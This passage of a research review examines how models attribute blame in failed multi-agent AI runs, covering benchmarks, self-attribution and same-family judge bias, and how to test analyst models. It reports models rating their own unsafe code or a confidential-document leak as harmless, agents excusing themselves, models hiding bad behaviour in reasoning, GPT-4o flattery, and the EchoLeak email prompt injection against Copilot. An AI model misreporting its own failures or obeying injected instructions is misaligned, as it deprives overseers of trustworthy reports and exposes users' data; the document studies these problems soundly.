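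This defence holds as long as developers use the label only to navigate a trace. The field's vocabulary makes that harder, because its papers refer to the "responsible" agent and to assigning responsibility. If someone copied the label into the "cause" field of a postmortem, the travel company would try to improve its planner and leave the mislabelled file in place. Someone commissioning a postmortem can ask for the step, but should also ask why the agent's action made sense given its instructions and information, and whether any agent could have succeeded from the starting point. The second question would have exposed the mislabelled file.

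### How often models find the right step

Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, tested whether models could identify the right agent and step in 184 failures. The models read each trace all at once, one step at a time, or by repeatedly halving it. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of failures but the right step in only 14.2%.

More recent models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on part of the same benchmark. The short traces average 9 steps and the long ones 29.

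| Model | Short traces: right agent | Short traces: right step | Long traces: right agent | Long traces: right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

The exact percentages imply that there were only 28 long traces, so Opus 4.8 found the right step in just one more of them than Opus 5. The gap between how often models name the right agent and how often they name the right step is more reliable. Naming the agent is easier because the same agent often acts many times, so a model can pick the wrong one of that agent's steps and still get credit for the agent.

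One common reason for missing the step that caused a failure is that the consequences of an error can look worse than the error. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this downstream contamination. In one of their cases, an agent clicked on the wrong link at step 12 and landed on an irrelevant page, and its later attempts to recover also went wrong. A method that scores each step separately tends to choose one of those later steps. Their method passes suspicion back from later steps to the earlier ones they depend on. With a small open model, it found the right step in 34% of long Who&When traces, compared with 22% for the best competing method using the same model.

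Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in one of the three systems they studied. Models identified the right step in 52% of cases when the failure step was in the last third of the run, but in only 8% when it was in the first third. The other two systems showed no such trend. Where the pattern occurs, models are more likely to make the same kind of mistake as in operator-blame bias, blaming an action close to the failure and missing the earlier decision that led to it.

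### Full traces and the agent's own view

Many traces record what each agent wrote but not what it read. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When failures, developers could not reliably name the responsible agent and step from such logs. They therefore built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failures with full traces. These traces include the agent's complete input at each step and the system's set-up, such as the agents' prompts and tools.

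| What the model could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and inputs, without the system's set-up | 57% | 23% |
| Outputs and the system's set-up, without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |

Chen and colleagues describe the change from 17% to 30% as a 76% improvement, which is correct but sounds larger than a gain of 13 percentage points. Letting the model rerun parts of the failed episode raised step accuracy further, to 33%. The model also knew the correct answer to the task in these tests. Without that answer, agent accuracy on full traces fell to 59% and step accuracy to 26%.

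An agent's inputs matter for assigning blame as well as for accuracy. An agent that reports a wrong price may have misread a correct list, or another agent may have given it the wrong one. The output looks the same either way, and only the input shows which happened. A postmortem based on outputs alone could therefore easily blame an agent for an error made earlier in the process.

### What the benchmark scores measure

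Annotators can disagree about which step is responsible for a failure, so Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Who&When Pro*, built 12,326 failures where the responsible step was known. They replayed a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, introduced an error there and let the run continue. According to *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026), the error came from an extra instruction added to the agent's prompt at that step. Strictly speaking, the researchers' instruction caused each failure, but the label names the agent that followed it.

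Xu and Gao tested models on 311 of these failures, all from an agent playing a text-based game. GPT-4.1 found the right step in 58.8%, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and OpenAI's o3 in 56.3%. A simple classifier found it in all 311 using only the wording of each step, with no way to notice one step contradicting another. An even simpler rule, picking the last step with any written reasoning, was right 99.7% of the time because the agent's reasoning stopped after the introduced error.

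Models trained on such data can learn the clue instead of the task. Xu and Gao trained two small models on the labels, and both scored at least 99.7%. When Xu and Gao filled in plausible reasoning after the error, the small models' scores fell by between 31 and 99 points, compared with 4 for GPT-4.1 and 9 for Claude Sonnet 5. Specialised attribution models therefore need testing on failures that arose naturally. On another benchmark, AFTraj, a word-based classifier was right on 66% of introduced errors but only 20% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 scored 48% and 55%. But the natural failures mostly came from different kinds of task, which may explain much of the difference.

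The choice of score can also hide indiscriminate blame. In a third benchmark, Aegis, the model has to name every faulty agent in a conversation. On a score that gives partial credit, GPT-4.1 got 50.0%, and a rule that blamed every agent got 49.2%. When Xu and Gao required exactly the right set of agents, GPT-4.1 got 20.7% and the rule got 1.5%. A test for blame bias needs a stricter score like this one, which penalises a model for accusing agents that did nothing wrong.

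*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that the real problem is looking for a single responsible step. Three experts marked every step that contributed to failure in 289 traces, explained why, and said what the agent should have done. They disagreed about the steps in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept an agent that started by writing code. The paper keeps all the answers and ranks the steps by how many experts chose them. A model sampled several times found many of the experts' attributions and gave similar reasons. The paper concludes that models only seemed bad at failure attribution because the benchmarks accepted one answer.

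Single-answer labels probably explain some of the mistakes, since a second reasonable answer should not count as wrong. Steps that every expert marked are also a good place to start repairs. But any method will look better when more answers count as correct, and single-answer labels can't explain all the mistakes. GPT-4.1 missed 41% of the errors in the text game, where the researchers had introduced the error and knew its position.

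Another possibility is that models have the relevant information but don't use it in their answers. Zheng and colleagues tested this in seven small open models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. The largest model identified the right step in 14% of short traces with the best prompt, while a probe identified it in 48%. They also strengthened the connection between the parts of the model that seemed to locate the error and those that wrote the answer, which raised the same model's accuracy to 30%.

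The probe result does not prove that the model understood the failure, because a probe learns from labelled examples and could pick up clues in the wording or position of a step, as the classifiers on Who&When Pro did. The gain from strengthening the connection is better evidence, because the model's own answers improved. Neither result shows whether much larger models have the same gap. Users of commercial models also can't strengthen the connection themselves.

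### Failures of system design

Another line of research classifies failures, including those caused by how people put a system together. Mert Cemri and colleagues published MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, in 2025. They derived its 14 categories from 150 traces and applied them to more than 1,600. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) summarises the main finding, which is that breakdowns in coordination and flaws in system design do as much harm as errors by individual models. The same survey cites an analysis of about 10,000 traces in which a badly specified plan did more damage than no plan.

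This supports looking beyond the agent, but someone still assigns the categories by reading a trace. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) points out that labels assigned this way can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that happened alongside it. In MAST, for example, failures to verify results were also frequent in successful runs. An analyst who finds a missing check in a failed run therefore shouldn't assume that it caused the failure.

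Cemri and colleagues also changed the design of some systems, and results improved by 9.4% and 15.6%. This experiment is stronger evidence that design matters, but it does not show which individual failures the original design had caused.

MAST can also fall short of explaining why an agent failed. IBM and UC Berkeley applied it to 310 traces of agents handling IT incidents. Its categories, such as "premature termination" (the agent gives up too soon) and "incorrect verification" (it wrongly reports success), describe what the agent did. An agent might give up early because its model is weak, because its instructions limit the number of steps, or because a tool returned a misleading error, and each cause needs a different fix.

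### Three kinds of cause for agent incidents

Ezell and colleagues offer a framework for this question that divides causes into three kinds. They draw on methods for investigating human error, including HFACS.

| Kind of cause | What it includes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the code connecting the model to users and tools | In 2025, a change to the standing instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up a political topic in unrelated conversations |
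| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the available information | A limit on database requests stops a customer-service agent from seeing an order history, so it gives generic advice |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | A coding agent overlooks an existing part of a program and plans a duplicate |

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" only to describe flaws in what an agent does or writes, not to suggest that agents think like people. Cognitive errors are closest to the incident, but Ezell and colleagues assume that these errors arise from system and contextual factors, so an analysis should not end with them.

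The framework gives a sensible result for the travel company's mislabelled file. The file is a contextual factor, the lack of any automatic check on its date is arguably a system factor, and there may be no cognitive error. The planner is a candidate for blame only if the trace shows that it did something wrong.

The framework was also useful for EchoLeak, a vulnerability that researchers discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An email containing hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private information. Ezell and colleagues used the public record to identify a system factor and a contextual factor. The system factor was that the surrounding software filtered out neither the malicious instructions nor the harmful output. The contextual factor was an attacker's email in an inbox that Copilot could read. They could not determine the cognitive error. Copilot may have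 mistaken the hidden instructions for its user's, or it may have recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. These errors would need different fixes, and only Microsoft had the records to determine which one occurred.

The framework covers the design of the system but has no separate category for decisions by the organisation that deploys the agent, such as rushing the launch, cutting the testing budget or removing human approval. An investigator can fill this gap with the upper levels of AcciMap. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) proposes a longer list of categories that includes authority, governance and the evaluator as well as the agent, and lets reviewers assign a primary cause and contributing causes.

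Its examples are useful for questions about permission. If an agent proposes a purchase over its correctly stated spending limit and the system blocks it, the failure mainly concerns the agent and its authority. If nobody gave the agent a relevant rule about accessibility, the fault may lie in its information about the world. If two systems give conflicting information about whether a parcel was shipped, reviewers can leave the case unresolved, whereas labeling it for a benchmark would require them to decide whether the agent had failed.

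### The records an investigation needs

Ezell and colleagues list three groups of records that help an investigator choose between these causes:

- **Activity logs** contain the developer's standing instructions, the user's prompts, and any outside information the agent read, such as web pages. They also contain the agent's written reasoning, its responses and actions, logs from the surrounding software, and details such as times and session identifiers. If the system uses several models, each needs its own log.
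- **System documentation and access** covers technical documents, a history of changes, and the code and other components of the system. It also covers the exact version and settings, and access to the model itself for anyone who needs to reconstruct the incident.
- **Tool information** covers each tool's name and version, what it allowed the agent to do, its instructions and access requirements, any stored data about the user, its state before and after the incident, and its errors.

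Investigators can easily overlook the history of changes to an AI system. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own had together caused the problem. A log of one conversation would show the flattery but not the changes behind it.

Developers may delete logs, so an organisation that runs agents should save the trace as soon as something goes wrong, or keep its own copies. When Ezell and colleagues wrote their paper, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and had agreements with some business customers to keep nothing. Because traces can contain private information, Ezell and colleagues suggest putting a redacted version in the incident report and giving full records to investigators who ask.

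An agent's written reasoning can be valuable evidence, because it may contain a false assumption or an openly stated plan to cheat. But it doesn't always reflect the process that produced the action, and some research suggests that models can learn to hide bad behaviour if developers penalise them for describing it. Investigators should therefore quote the reasoning as something the agent wrote, and look for confirmation in the agent's actions.

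### Harsher or more lenient towards machines

It isn't clear whether models blame machines too much or too little. In one test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 blamed driverless cars more than human drivers for the same harm, which suggests that a model might judge an agent more severely than a person who made the same mistake. But both models are long out of date, and assigning blame for a road accident differs from finding the cause of a software failure.

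More recent evidence points the other way. Hu, Shukla and Huang, in *Verifying the Verifiers*, studied coding agents that had failed benchmark tasks. Sometimes the agent had made a mistake, and sometimes the task was defective, because its instructions were ambiguous, its tests gave inconsistent results or its software environment was broken. Human annotators agreed closely on which was which, with a kappa of 0.93. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.)

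Hu and colleagues then had three models make the same judgement in three ways: from text alone, as an agent that could read the files, and as an agent that could also run code. GPT-5.2 Codex did best when it could run code, reaching a kappa of 0.83. The weaker models erred mostly by blaming the task, writing plausible defences of the agent instead of finding the root cause.

This is the opposite of operator-blame bias, and it could be just as harmful. A company that accepted these verdicts would repair sound tests and keep a faulty agent. Blaming the system without checking can be as careless as blaming "human error". Hu and colleagues found that running the code helped some models check their explanations.

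The two results don't necessarily conflict, because one compares a machine with a person and the other compares an agent with its task. A model could blame a machine more than a person and still blame the task more than the agent. An organisation could check a current model with paired versions of the same incident, one with an employee as the operator and one with an AI agent. Some incidents should be the operator's fault and others the task's, to catch a model that always defends the operator.

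## When a model investigates itself or a model of the same family

When an AI agent fails, the most convenient model to use for the postmortem is often the one that ran the agent. The organisation already pays for it, and the whole episode may still be in its conversation. The next most convenient is a model of the same family, meaning one from the same developer and model line.

A model that investigates its own failure, or that of a model in the same family, could be biased in two opposite directions. Operator-blame bias would make it too harsh, because the failed agent is the operator. A bias in favour of itself or its family would make it too lenient, shifting blame to the user, the tools or the environment. A model could have both biases, which might roughly cancel out across many incidents while still distorting individual postmortems.

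Apparent leniency can also come from a misconception that both models share. Suppose a coding agent deletes customer records because it mistakes a command for a harmless preview. An analyst model with the same misconception reads the trace, makes the same mistake and looks elsewhere for the cause. The analyst would clear anyone who ran that command, so this isn't favouritism. Hiding the agent's identity might reduce favouritism, but it wouldn't correct the misconception.

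### The same failure judged from two roles

Actor-observer asymmetry is the tendency to blame one's own failures on circumstances and the same failures in others on their faults. Malberg and colleagues found a slight asymmetry in GPT-4o using very short stories. In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for it in failures of AI agents. Their Ambiguous Failure Benchmark has 200 short traces, half with an agent working for a person and half with one agent carrying out another's instructions.

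GPT-5.1 wrote the traces, with instructions to give every failure two plausible explanations. In one trace, an agent asks another to "clean up" a file of code, and the second agent deletes the unused imports and functions. Perhaps the request was too vague, or the second agent should have asked for clarification.

Each model judged every trace twice, once as the actor, told that it had performed the actions itself, and once as the observer, told that it was reviewing another agent's actions. Both times, it had to choose between an internal cause (the agent's own fault) and an external one.

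In 22 of the 100 human-agent traces, GPT-5 blamed an outside cause in the actor role but the agent in the observer role. It did the reverse in one trace. It blamed the agent in both roles in 72 traces and an outside cause in both roles in 5. It therefore blamed an outside cause 27 times as actor (22 + 5) and 6 times as observer (1 + 5). The table gives these totals for all six models.

| Model | Human-agent: external verdicts as actor | Human-agent: as observer | Agent-agent: as actor | Agent-agent: as observer |
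|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 1 | 55 | 35 |
| GPT-5 | 27 | 6 | 57 | 44 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 4 | 63 | 45 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15 | 4 | 61 | 38 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45 | 20 | 65 | 39 |
| QwQ-32B | 23 | 8 | 68 | 47 |

Every model blamed outside causes more often in the actor role. A model that answers partly at random would also change some verdicts between roles, but in both directions, so chance can't explain a split of 22 to 1. Models still accepted some blame in the actor role. GPT-5, for example, blamed itself in 73 of the 100 human-agent traces.

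GPT-5.1 blamed the agent in both roles in 94 of the human-agent traces but only 42 of the agent-agent ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the more advanced models tend to side with the human user. Another explanation is that the two sets contain different stories. For the human-agent set, GPT-5.1 was told to include a normal, valid request that left out a constraint "that seems obvious to a human". An agent that misses an obvious constraint is arguably at fault, so many of the 94 verdicts may be reasonable.

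The benchmark has no true answers, so it can't show which role produces better judgements. The forced choice also prevents a model from answering that both causes contributed, which is the most natural verdict when a failure has two plausible causes. A prompt assigned the roles, and no model had taken the actions it was judging. The observer was also given a reviewer's job, which may encourage fault-finding regardless of who did the work.

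Li and colleagues also built tests with known causes, in which an agent answered questions from documents or databases that another component had retrieved. They classed a failure as external if the necessary evidence was missing, and internal if the agent had the evidence but still answered wrongly. On the financial questions, QwQ-32B changed its verdict in 18.1% of cases depending on whether it was cast as the actor or the reviewer, usually excusing itself as the actor, and only 54.9% of its verdicts were correct. But the prompts described the actor as "defensive" and the reviewer as "critical", so the result partly shows that the model followed its instructions. Training a small model on such cases reduced the asymmetry.

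### Rating an action the model has just taken

Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate an action more favourably when the action appears to be its own. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Self-Attribution Bias* by keeping the action fixed and changing where it appeared in the conversation. In the baseline, a user pasted the action into a new conversation and asked for a rating. In the other versions, the model rated the action in the same response that produced it, or in answer to a follow-up question.

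They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on several kinds of task:

- fixing real software problems, where existing tests show whether the fix works
- writing code after reading planted comments that encourage unsafe practices
- handling computer-use situations such as phishing emails and fake virus warnings
- processing company email under pressure, with an opportunity to leak confidential documents

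The researchers measured how well the ratings separated working software fixes from faulty ones using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one. GPT-5 scored 0.99 when it rated its own fixes in a new conversation, 0.92 when it rated them in answer to a follow-up question, and 0.89 when it rated each fix in the same response. At 0.89, it put about one pair in nine in the wrong order, compared with one in a hundred at 0.99. Most of the drop came from higher ratings for faulty code, which is the kind a postmortem has to examine.

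The effect on decisions could be large. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve unsafe code when the code appeared to be its own. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own previous action. Large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently reduce the effect.

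The bias was strongest when the model had produced the action itself. When the researchers put another model's code in the same place in the conversation, the inflated ratings often disappeared. The questions were the same, so their wording can't explain the difference. Khullar and colleagues infer that a model in some way recognises its own recent output, though they did not establish the mechanism. They compare the effect to people defending a choice because they made it.

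This makes the bias easy to miss in testing. A developer will usually check a reviewing model on a fixed set of examples written by other models or people. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.99 on GPT-5's fixes even when the conversation presented them as its own, so this test would suggest that the follow-up question was harmless. In use, the model would be rating work it had just produced, and GPT-5 scored 0.89 to 0.92 when it did this. Some tests on fixed material even show the opposite effect. Seven of the ten models rated ready-made essays as more harmful, on average, when the conversation attributed the essays to them.

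Stating who wrote the code had little effect on risk ratings. Average ratings typically stayed within half a point out of ten, whether the prompt attributed the code to the model, to another model or to nobody. A sentence in the prompt did change many verdicts in the Ambiguous Failure Benchmark, but that benchmark forced a choice between two evenly balanced causes, where a small influence can reverse the answer, and its prompts assigned a job as well as an author.

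*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most models correct an error in outside text more readily than the same error in their own output. Starting the next sentence with a word such as "But" or "However" led the models to correct more of their own errors, which suggests that they could recognise the errors but did not start looking for them.

Asking an agent "What went wrong?" at the end of a failed session closely resembles the follow-up question that inflated the ratings. But Khullar and colleagues asked for ratings of single actions, in tasks much shorter than a typical agent's session, and the models did not know that anything had failed. Knowing the outcome might make an analyst harsher. Even so, the person commissioning the postmortem can easily copy the trace into a new conversation, which largely avoided the bias in these tests.

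### Agents that seem to protect themselves

Agents' reports about their own failures can look self-protective when they are not, as in Arslan's simulated supply chain. When three companies shared the chain's six steps, GPT-4.1 Mini identified the right step for 44.3% of defects that came from other companies but only 13.4% of those from its own. With six companies, the figures were 37.2% and 6.1%. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same pattern.

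Position in the chain explained the gap. When each company had one step, a defect from an agent's own company always entered at that agent's own step. The agent found the defect in its incoming material and concluded that it came from an earlier step. Defects from other companies entered at other steps, where the same conclusion could be right.

Arslan checked this in runs where one company owned all six steps, so no agent had a company to protect. Among agents one step after the defect, accuracy still ranged from 5.4% to 97.7%, depending on where the defect had entered. At matching positions, accuracy was similar in one-company and three-company runs: 97.7% and 97.6% at one position, 5.4% and 1.6% at another, and 16.4% and 17.3% at a third. Once position was held fixed, no evidence of self-excusing remained. However, all the agents in a run used the same model, so the test could not detect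 loyalty to a model, only to a company.

Anyone comparing self-reports in a real system faces the same problem. An agent at the start of a process sees different evidence from one at the end, and may wrongly blame others simply because of what it can see.

Agents can also take too much responsibility. *XYEval* (2026) added misleading advice to users' requests and examined what the agents wrote. The agents often presented the advice as their own idea, with phrases such as "I think", and statements of this kind more than doubled. An analyst that reads only the agent's later reasoning could blame the agent for a theory the user supplied. The record therefore needs to include the original request, even when the agent never refers to it.

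*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) measured credit and blame directly, in a game where partners shared the result of a joint decision. People who held the safer position claimed 47% of the credit for a success but accepted 30% of the blame for a loss. The agents' bias was smaller, but they chose the middle of the scale in 74% of rounds, so their even splits may have been a default answer rather than a fair assessment.

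### Letting the agents audit each other

If agents know things about their own work that an outside reader would miss, it might be better to ask all of them what caused a failure. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz et al., 2026) tested this with systems of two to twelve agents. Each agent reviews its own part of the episode, notes anything unusual about itself or the others, and privately votes on which components caused the failure. The choices can include software, hardware and people as well as agents, which avoids one limitation of ordinary failure attribution.

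The researchers compared the combined vote with one outside evaluator that read the full record. They used 121 failures from Who&When and two sets of planted faults, one in a simulated children's rehabilitation clinic and one in a stock-trading system. The table shows how often each method named exactly the right components.

| Failures | Model | One outside evaluator | Independent reviews and private votes |
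|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 30.6% | 55.4% |
| Who&When | GPT-OSS 120B | 40.5% | 47.9% |
| Who&When | GPT-OSS 20B | 36.4% | 49.6% |
| Rehabilitation | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| Rehabilitation | GPT-OSS 120B | 32.0% | 46.7% |
| Rehabilitation | GPT-OSS 20B | 12.7% | 30.7% |
| Trading | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.9% | 85.3% |
| Trading | GPT-OSS 120B | 33.3% | 83.3% |
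| Trading | GPT-OSS 20B | 40.2% | 66.7% |

The agents did better in all nine comparisons, and in eight the difference was statistically significant. Letting them read each other's reviews before voting made no significant difference on Who&When or the rehabilitation failures, but on the trading failures it lowered accuracy by 49 points for both DeepSeek and GPT-OSS 120B. That left DeepSeek well below the single evaluator and GPT-OSS 120B about level with it. The trading records contained a strange but harmless error in one analyst's data. Agents voting alone usually ignored it and named the agent at fault. After reading that many other agents had mentioned the error, they added that analyst to their votes, and the group blamed the wrong agent. Letting the agents question each other recovered only part of the lost accuracy with these two models, and made the full procedure roughly 80 to 110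 times as expensive as the single evaluator.

The gain over the outside evaluator may not have come from self-knowledge. The agents had several votes while the evaluator had one attempt, so a fairer comparison would have given the evaluator several independent attempts. The voting procedure was also given the number of faulty components and picked that many, whereas the evaluator had to work out the number. The evaluator always used the same underlying model as the agents, so the experiment did not compare a same-family analyst with one from a different family.

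The single evaluator almost never identified the clinic's diagnosing agent, which acted first. It found the exact cause in at most 2 of the 60 trials per model that involved that agent, and typically blamed a later agent or reported no fault. This pattern resembles operator-blame bias, since the later agents were closer to the outcome.

The agents did not generally shift blame to people. In 50 trials, a child's parent had contributed to the failure by pressing the clinic to exceed the safe number of sessions. With the full procedure, including the questioning, GPT-OSS 20B got none of these trials right, GPT-OSS 120B got 5, and DeepSeek got 31. The two GPT-OSS models almost never blamed the parent, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they favoured fellow agents.

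### Preference for the same family

Most research on favouritism concerns model judges, which are models that grade or compare other models' work. A judge that gives its own family high marks may simply be right, so a fair test needs other judges' opinions of the same work. The excess is

excess = (judge's mark for its own family − judge's mark for others) − (the same gap as outside judges see it).

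In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 rated Claude models 0.34 points higher than other models across about 450 transcripts of models under pressure. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro also rated the Claude models higher, by 0.39 and 0.35 points. Claude Opus 4.5's gap was 0.03 points smaller than the average of the other two (0.37), so there is no sign that it favoured its own family.

Other comparisons involving AI agents did find an excess:

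- In *GAUGE* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 favoured Claude agents by 0.75 points on a seven-point scale, relative to GPT-5.5. The two judges still ranked the agents in much the same order.
- *AgentLens* (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same pairs of coding sessions. In 18% of comparisons each judge preferred its own family's agent, and in 5% each preferred the other's. Half of the excess came from ratings of how pleasant the agent was to work with, and both judges preferred the GPT-5.5 agent on average.
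- In *K-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol was the strictest judge of scientific agents but was much less strict with its own runs. It ranked its sibling GPT-5.6 Luna second of nine models, while both other judges ranked Luna fourth.

Judging whether an agent misbehaved is closer to a postmortem than judging which agent was better. *INFUSE* (2026) asked three judges whether hidden instructions had taken over an agent in 2,996 episodes. Compared with the judges from Anthropic and Google, GPT-4o-mini was 2.4 percentage points more lenient towards GPT agents than towards others. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, also found a modest tendency for judges to excuse unacceptable responses from their own model family, after adjusting for each judge's strictness and each model's quality.

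In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) show that a judge's measured bias toward its own model family depends on the method of comparison. They ran 9,312 comparisons among four families of open models, and no judge graded its own output. When they compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for others, Qwen looked strongly biased (16 points) and Yi unbiased. But this measure also reflects answer quality, and Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. When they instead compared how each family's answers did with its own judge and with the other judges, all four judges favored their own family, by between 3.4 points (Llama) and 8.4 points (Gemma).

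Familiarity may explain much of this preference. Text from its own family is easier for a judge to predict, and adjusting for predictability reduced the measured preference by 61%, though this does not prove that familiarity caused it. If familiarity is the cause, hiding the model's name would not help much, because the style would remain. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked eight medical answers without seeing who wrote them, and still placed their own family's answers an average of 1.27 positions higher than other judges did. That average includes answers by the judging model itself, so it can't separate family preference from self-preference.

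The evidence is mixed. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference for a model's own text, and describes the effect across the literature as real but small, uneven and mostly due to style. It cites a study of 20 judges in which eight favoured their own work and nine judged it more harshly. An older comparison, *Play Favorites* (2025), found family bias in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral judges. Even where a preference exists, it may not be the judge's largest fault. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, swapping the order of the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of cases.

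### Errors that models share

Shared errors are a separate risk, and using an outside model only partly reduces them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a judge model tends to mark a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the judge, particularly those from the same provider.

Researchers express the loss as a number of independent votes. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

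n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product descriptions, measured a correlation of 0.53 between judges of the same family and 0.34 between judges of different families. Its 21 judges were worth about 2.6 votes. For only two judges, the formula gives 1.31 votes when they share a family and 1.49 when they don't. The outside judge adds more information, but agreement between the two is still much weaker than it looks.

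Larger panels of judges also make shared errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent votes and reports that changing the model family does not remove the shared errors. Two analyst models that both clear an agent of blame may therefore have missed the same mistake.

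### A same-family analyst or an outside one

No published study appears to have tested whether models favor their own family when they analyze incidents. Such a test would need analysts from at least two families to examine failures of agents from each family, with the causes known in advance. A study by In and colleagues came close. It had models from OpenAI and Anthropic grade explanations of agent failures, and the choice of grader hardly changed the rankings. But the study checked the grading of analyses, not whether an analyst excused its own family's agents.

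The argument for a same-family analyst is that it may know the agent's habits, such as how it usually interprets a vague request. The nearest evidence comes from *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), which compared same-model and outside-model review of code and documents for errors. Same-model review scored slightly higher on code (F1 of 40.7% against 37.2%), and outside-model review scored much higher on documents (42.1% against 24.5%). The researchers suggest that the model's own programming knowledge helped with code, but they did not test this. A postmortem of an agent failure usually involves both code and documents.

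An outside analyst also has to be capable enough to help. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed and revised each other's code. Claude repaired 26 of GPT-5.5's failing programs and broke 5 working ones, while GPT-5.5 repaired 21 and broke 6 when reviewing its own code. GPT-5.5 repaired 3 of Claude's programs and broke 13, so Claude's code was better without the outside review. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), the best reviewer depended on the bias. When a false appeal to authority misled a Qwen model, a same-family reviewer raised accuracy from 66.5% to 74.0%, but an outside reviewer did better on three of the four biases tested.

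Using another company's model does not guarantee an independent investigation. *Preference Leakage* (2025) counts two models as related if one was developed from the other or trained on its outputs, even when different companies sell them. Developers don't always disclose this, so an organisation may have to look for signs of a relationship by comparing the models' mistakes on past incidents.

For a minor failure, a capable model of the same family is probably adequate if it reads the full trace in a new conversation. For a serious failure, an equally capable model from another family is the better default, because it avoids any family preference and shares somewhat fewer errors with the agent. The failed agent's explanation of why it took a step may still be useful, but any verdict in it belongs in the separate file that the analyst sees only after a first draft.

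If the budget allows two analysts, it is sensible to use one from each family. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, a same-model review combined with an outside review found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two same-model reviews. The analysts should write their drafts without seeing each other's, because sharing opinions early did the most damage in the trading experiment. If the drafts disagree about the agent's part in the failure, a person can check the trace or replay the episode.

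## How to test an analyst model for blame bias

An organisation can test an analyst model on its own kinds of incident before relying on it. Of the five main tests, the easier ones prove less. Counting blame language measures only tone. Measuring the share of causes that the model attributes to individuals shows how heavily it blames operators, but not whether the blame is justified. Changing a detail that should not matter, while keeping the facts of the incident the same, can show that the detail affects the model's verdict. Testing the model on incidents with planted causes can show how often it is wrong and in which direction. Replaying a real failure can check the model's explanation of it.

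### Counting blame language

A short script can count phrases such as "careless", "should have" and "failed to" in each draft. The counts are useful for comparing two prompts on the same incident, but they are a poor guide to whom the model blames. Oguz counted the opposite kind of phrase, such as "shared responsibility" and "multi-stakeholder approach", and found at least one in 265 of the 288 prevention answers. Later in the same conversations, the models named the driver as most responsible 188 times, so at least 165 conversations contained both a phrase of this kind and a verdict against the driver.

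A script also can't distinguish "the technician failed to check the name" from "the server failed to restart", and it will miss an accusation in neutral words, such as "the outage occurred because the technician chose the live server". A human reader can judge such sentences in context, using a checklist like the report-rating tool from healthcare.

### Scoring the share of individual causes

Oguz also proposed a numerical measure, the Individual Attribution Ratio (IAR). It uses the ratings from 1 to 5 that the models gave to the six AcciMap levels:

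IAR = rating of the individual level / sum of the ratings of all six levels.

In Oguz's example, the individual level is rated 5 and the others are rated 2, 3, 1, 2 and 2. The ratings sum to 15, so the ratio is 5/15 = 0.33.

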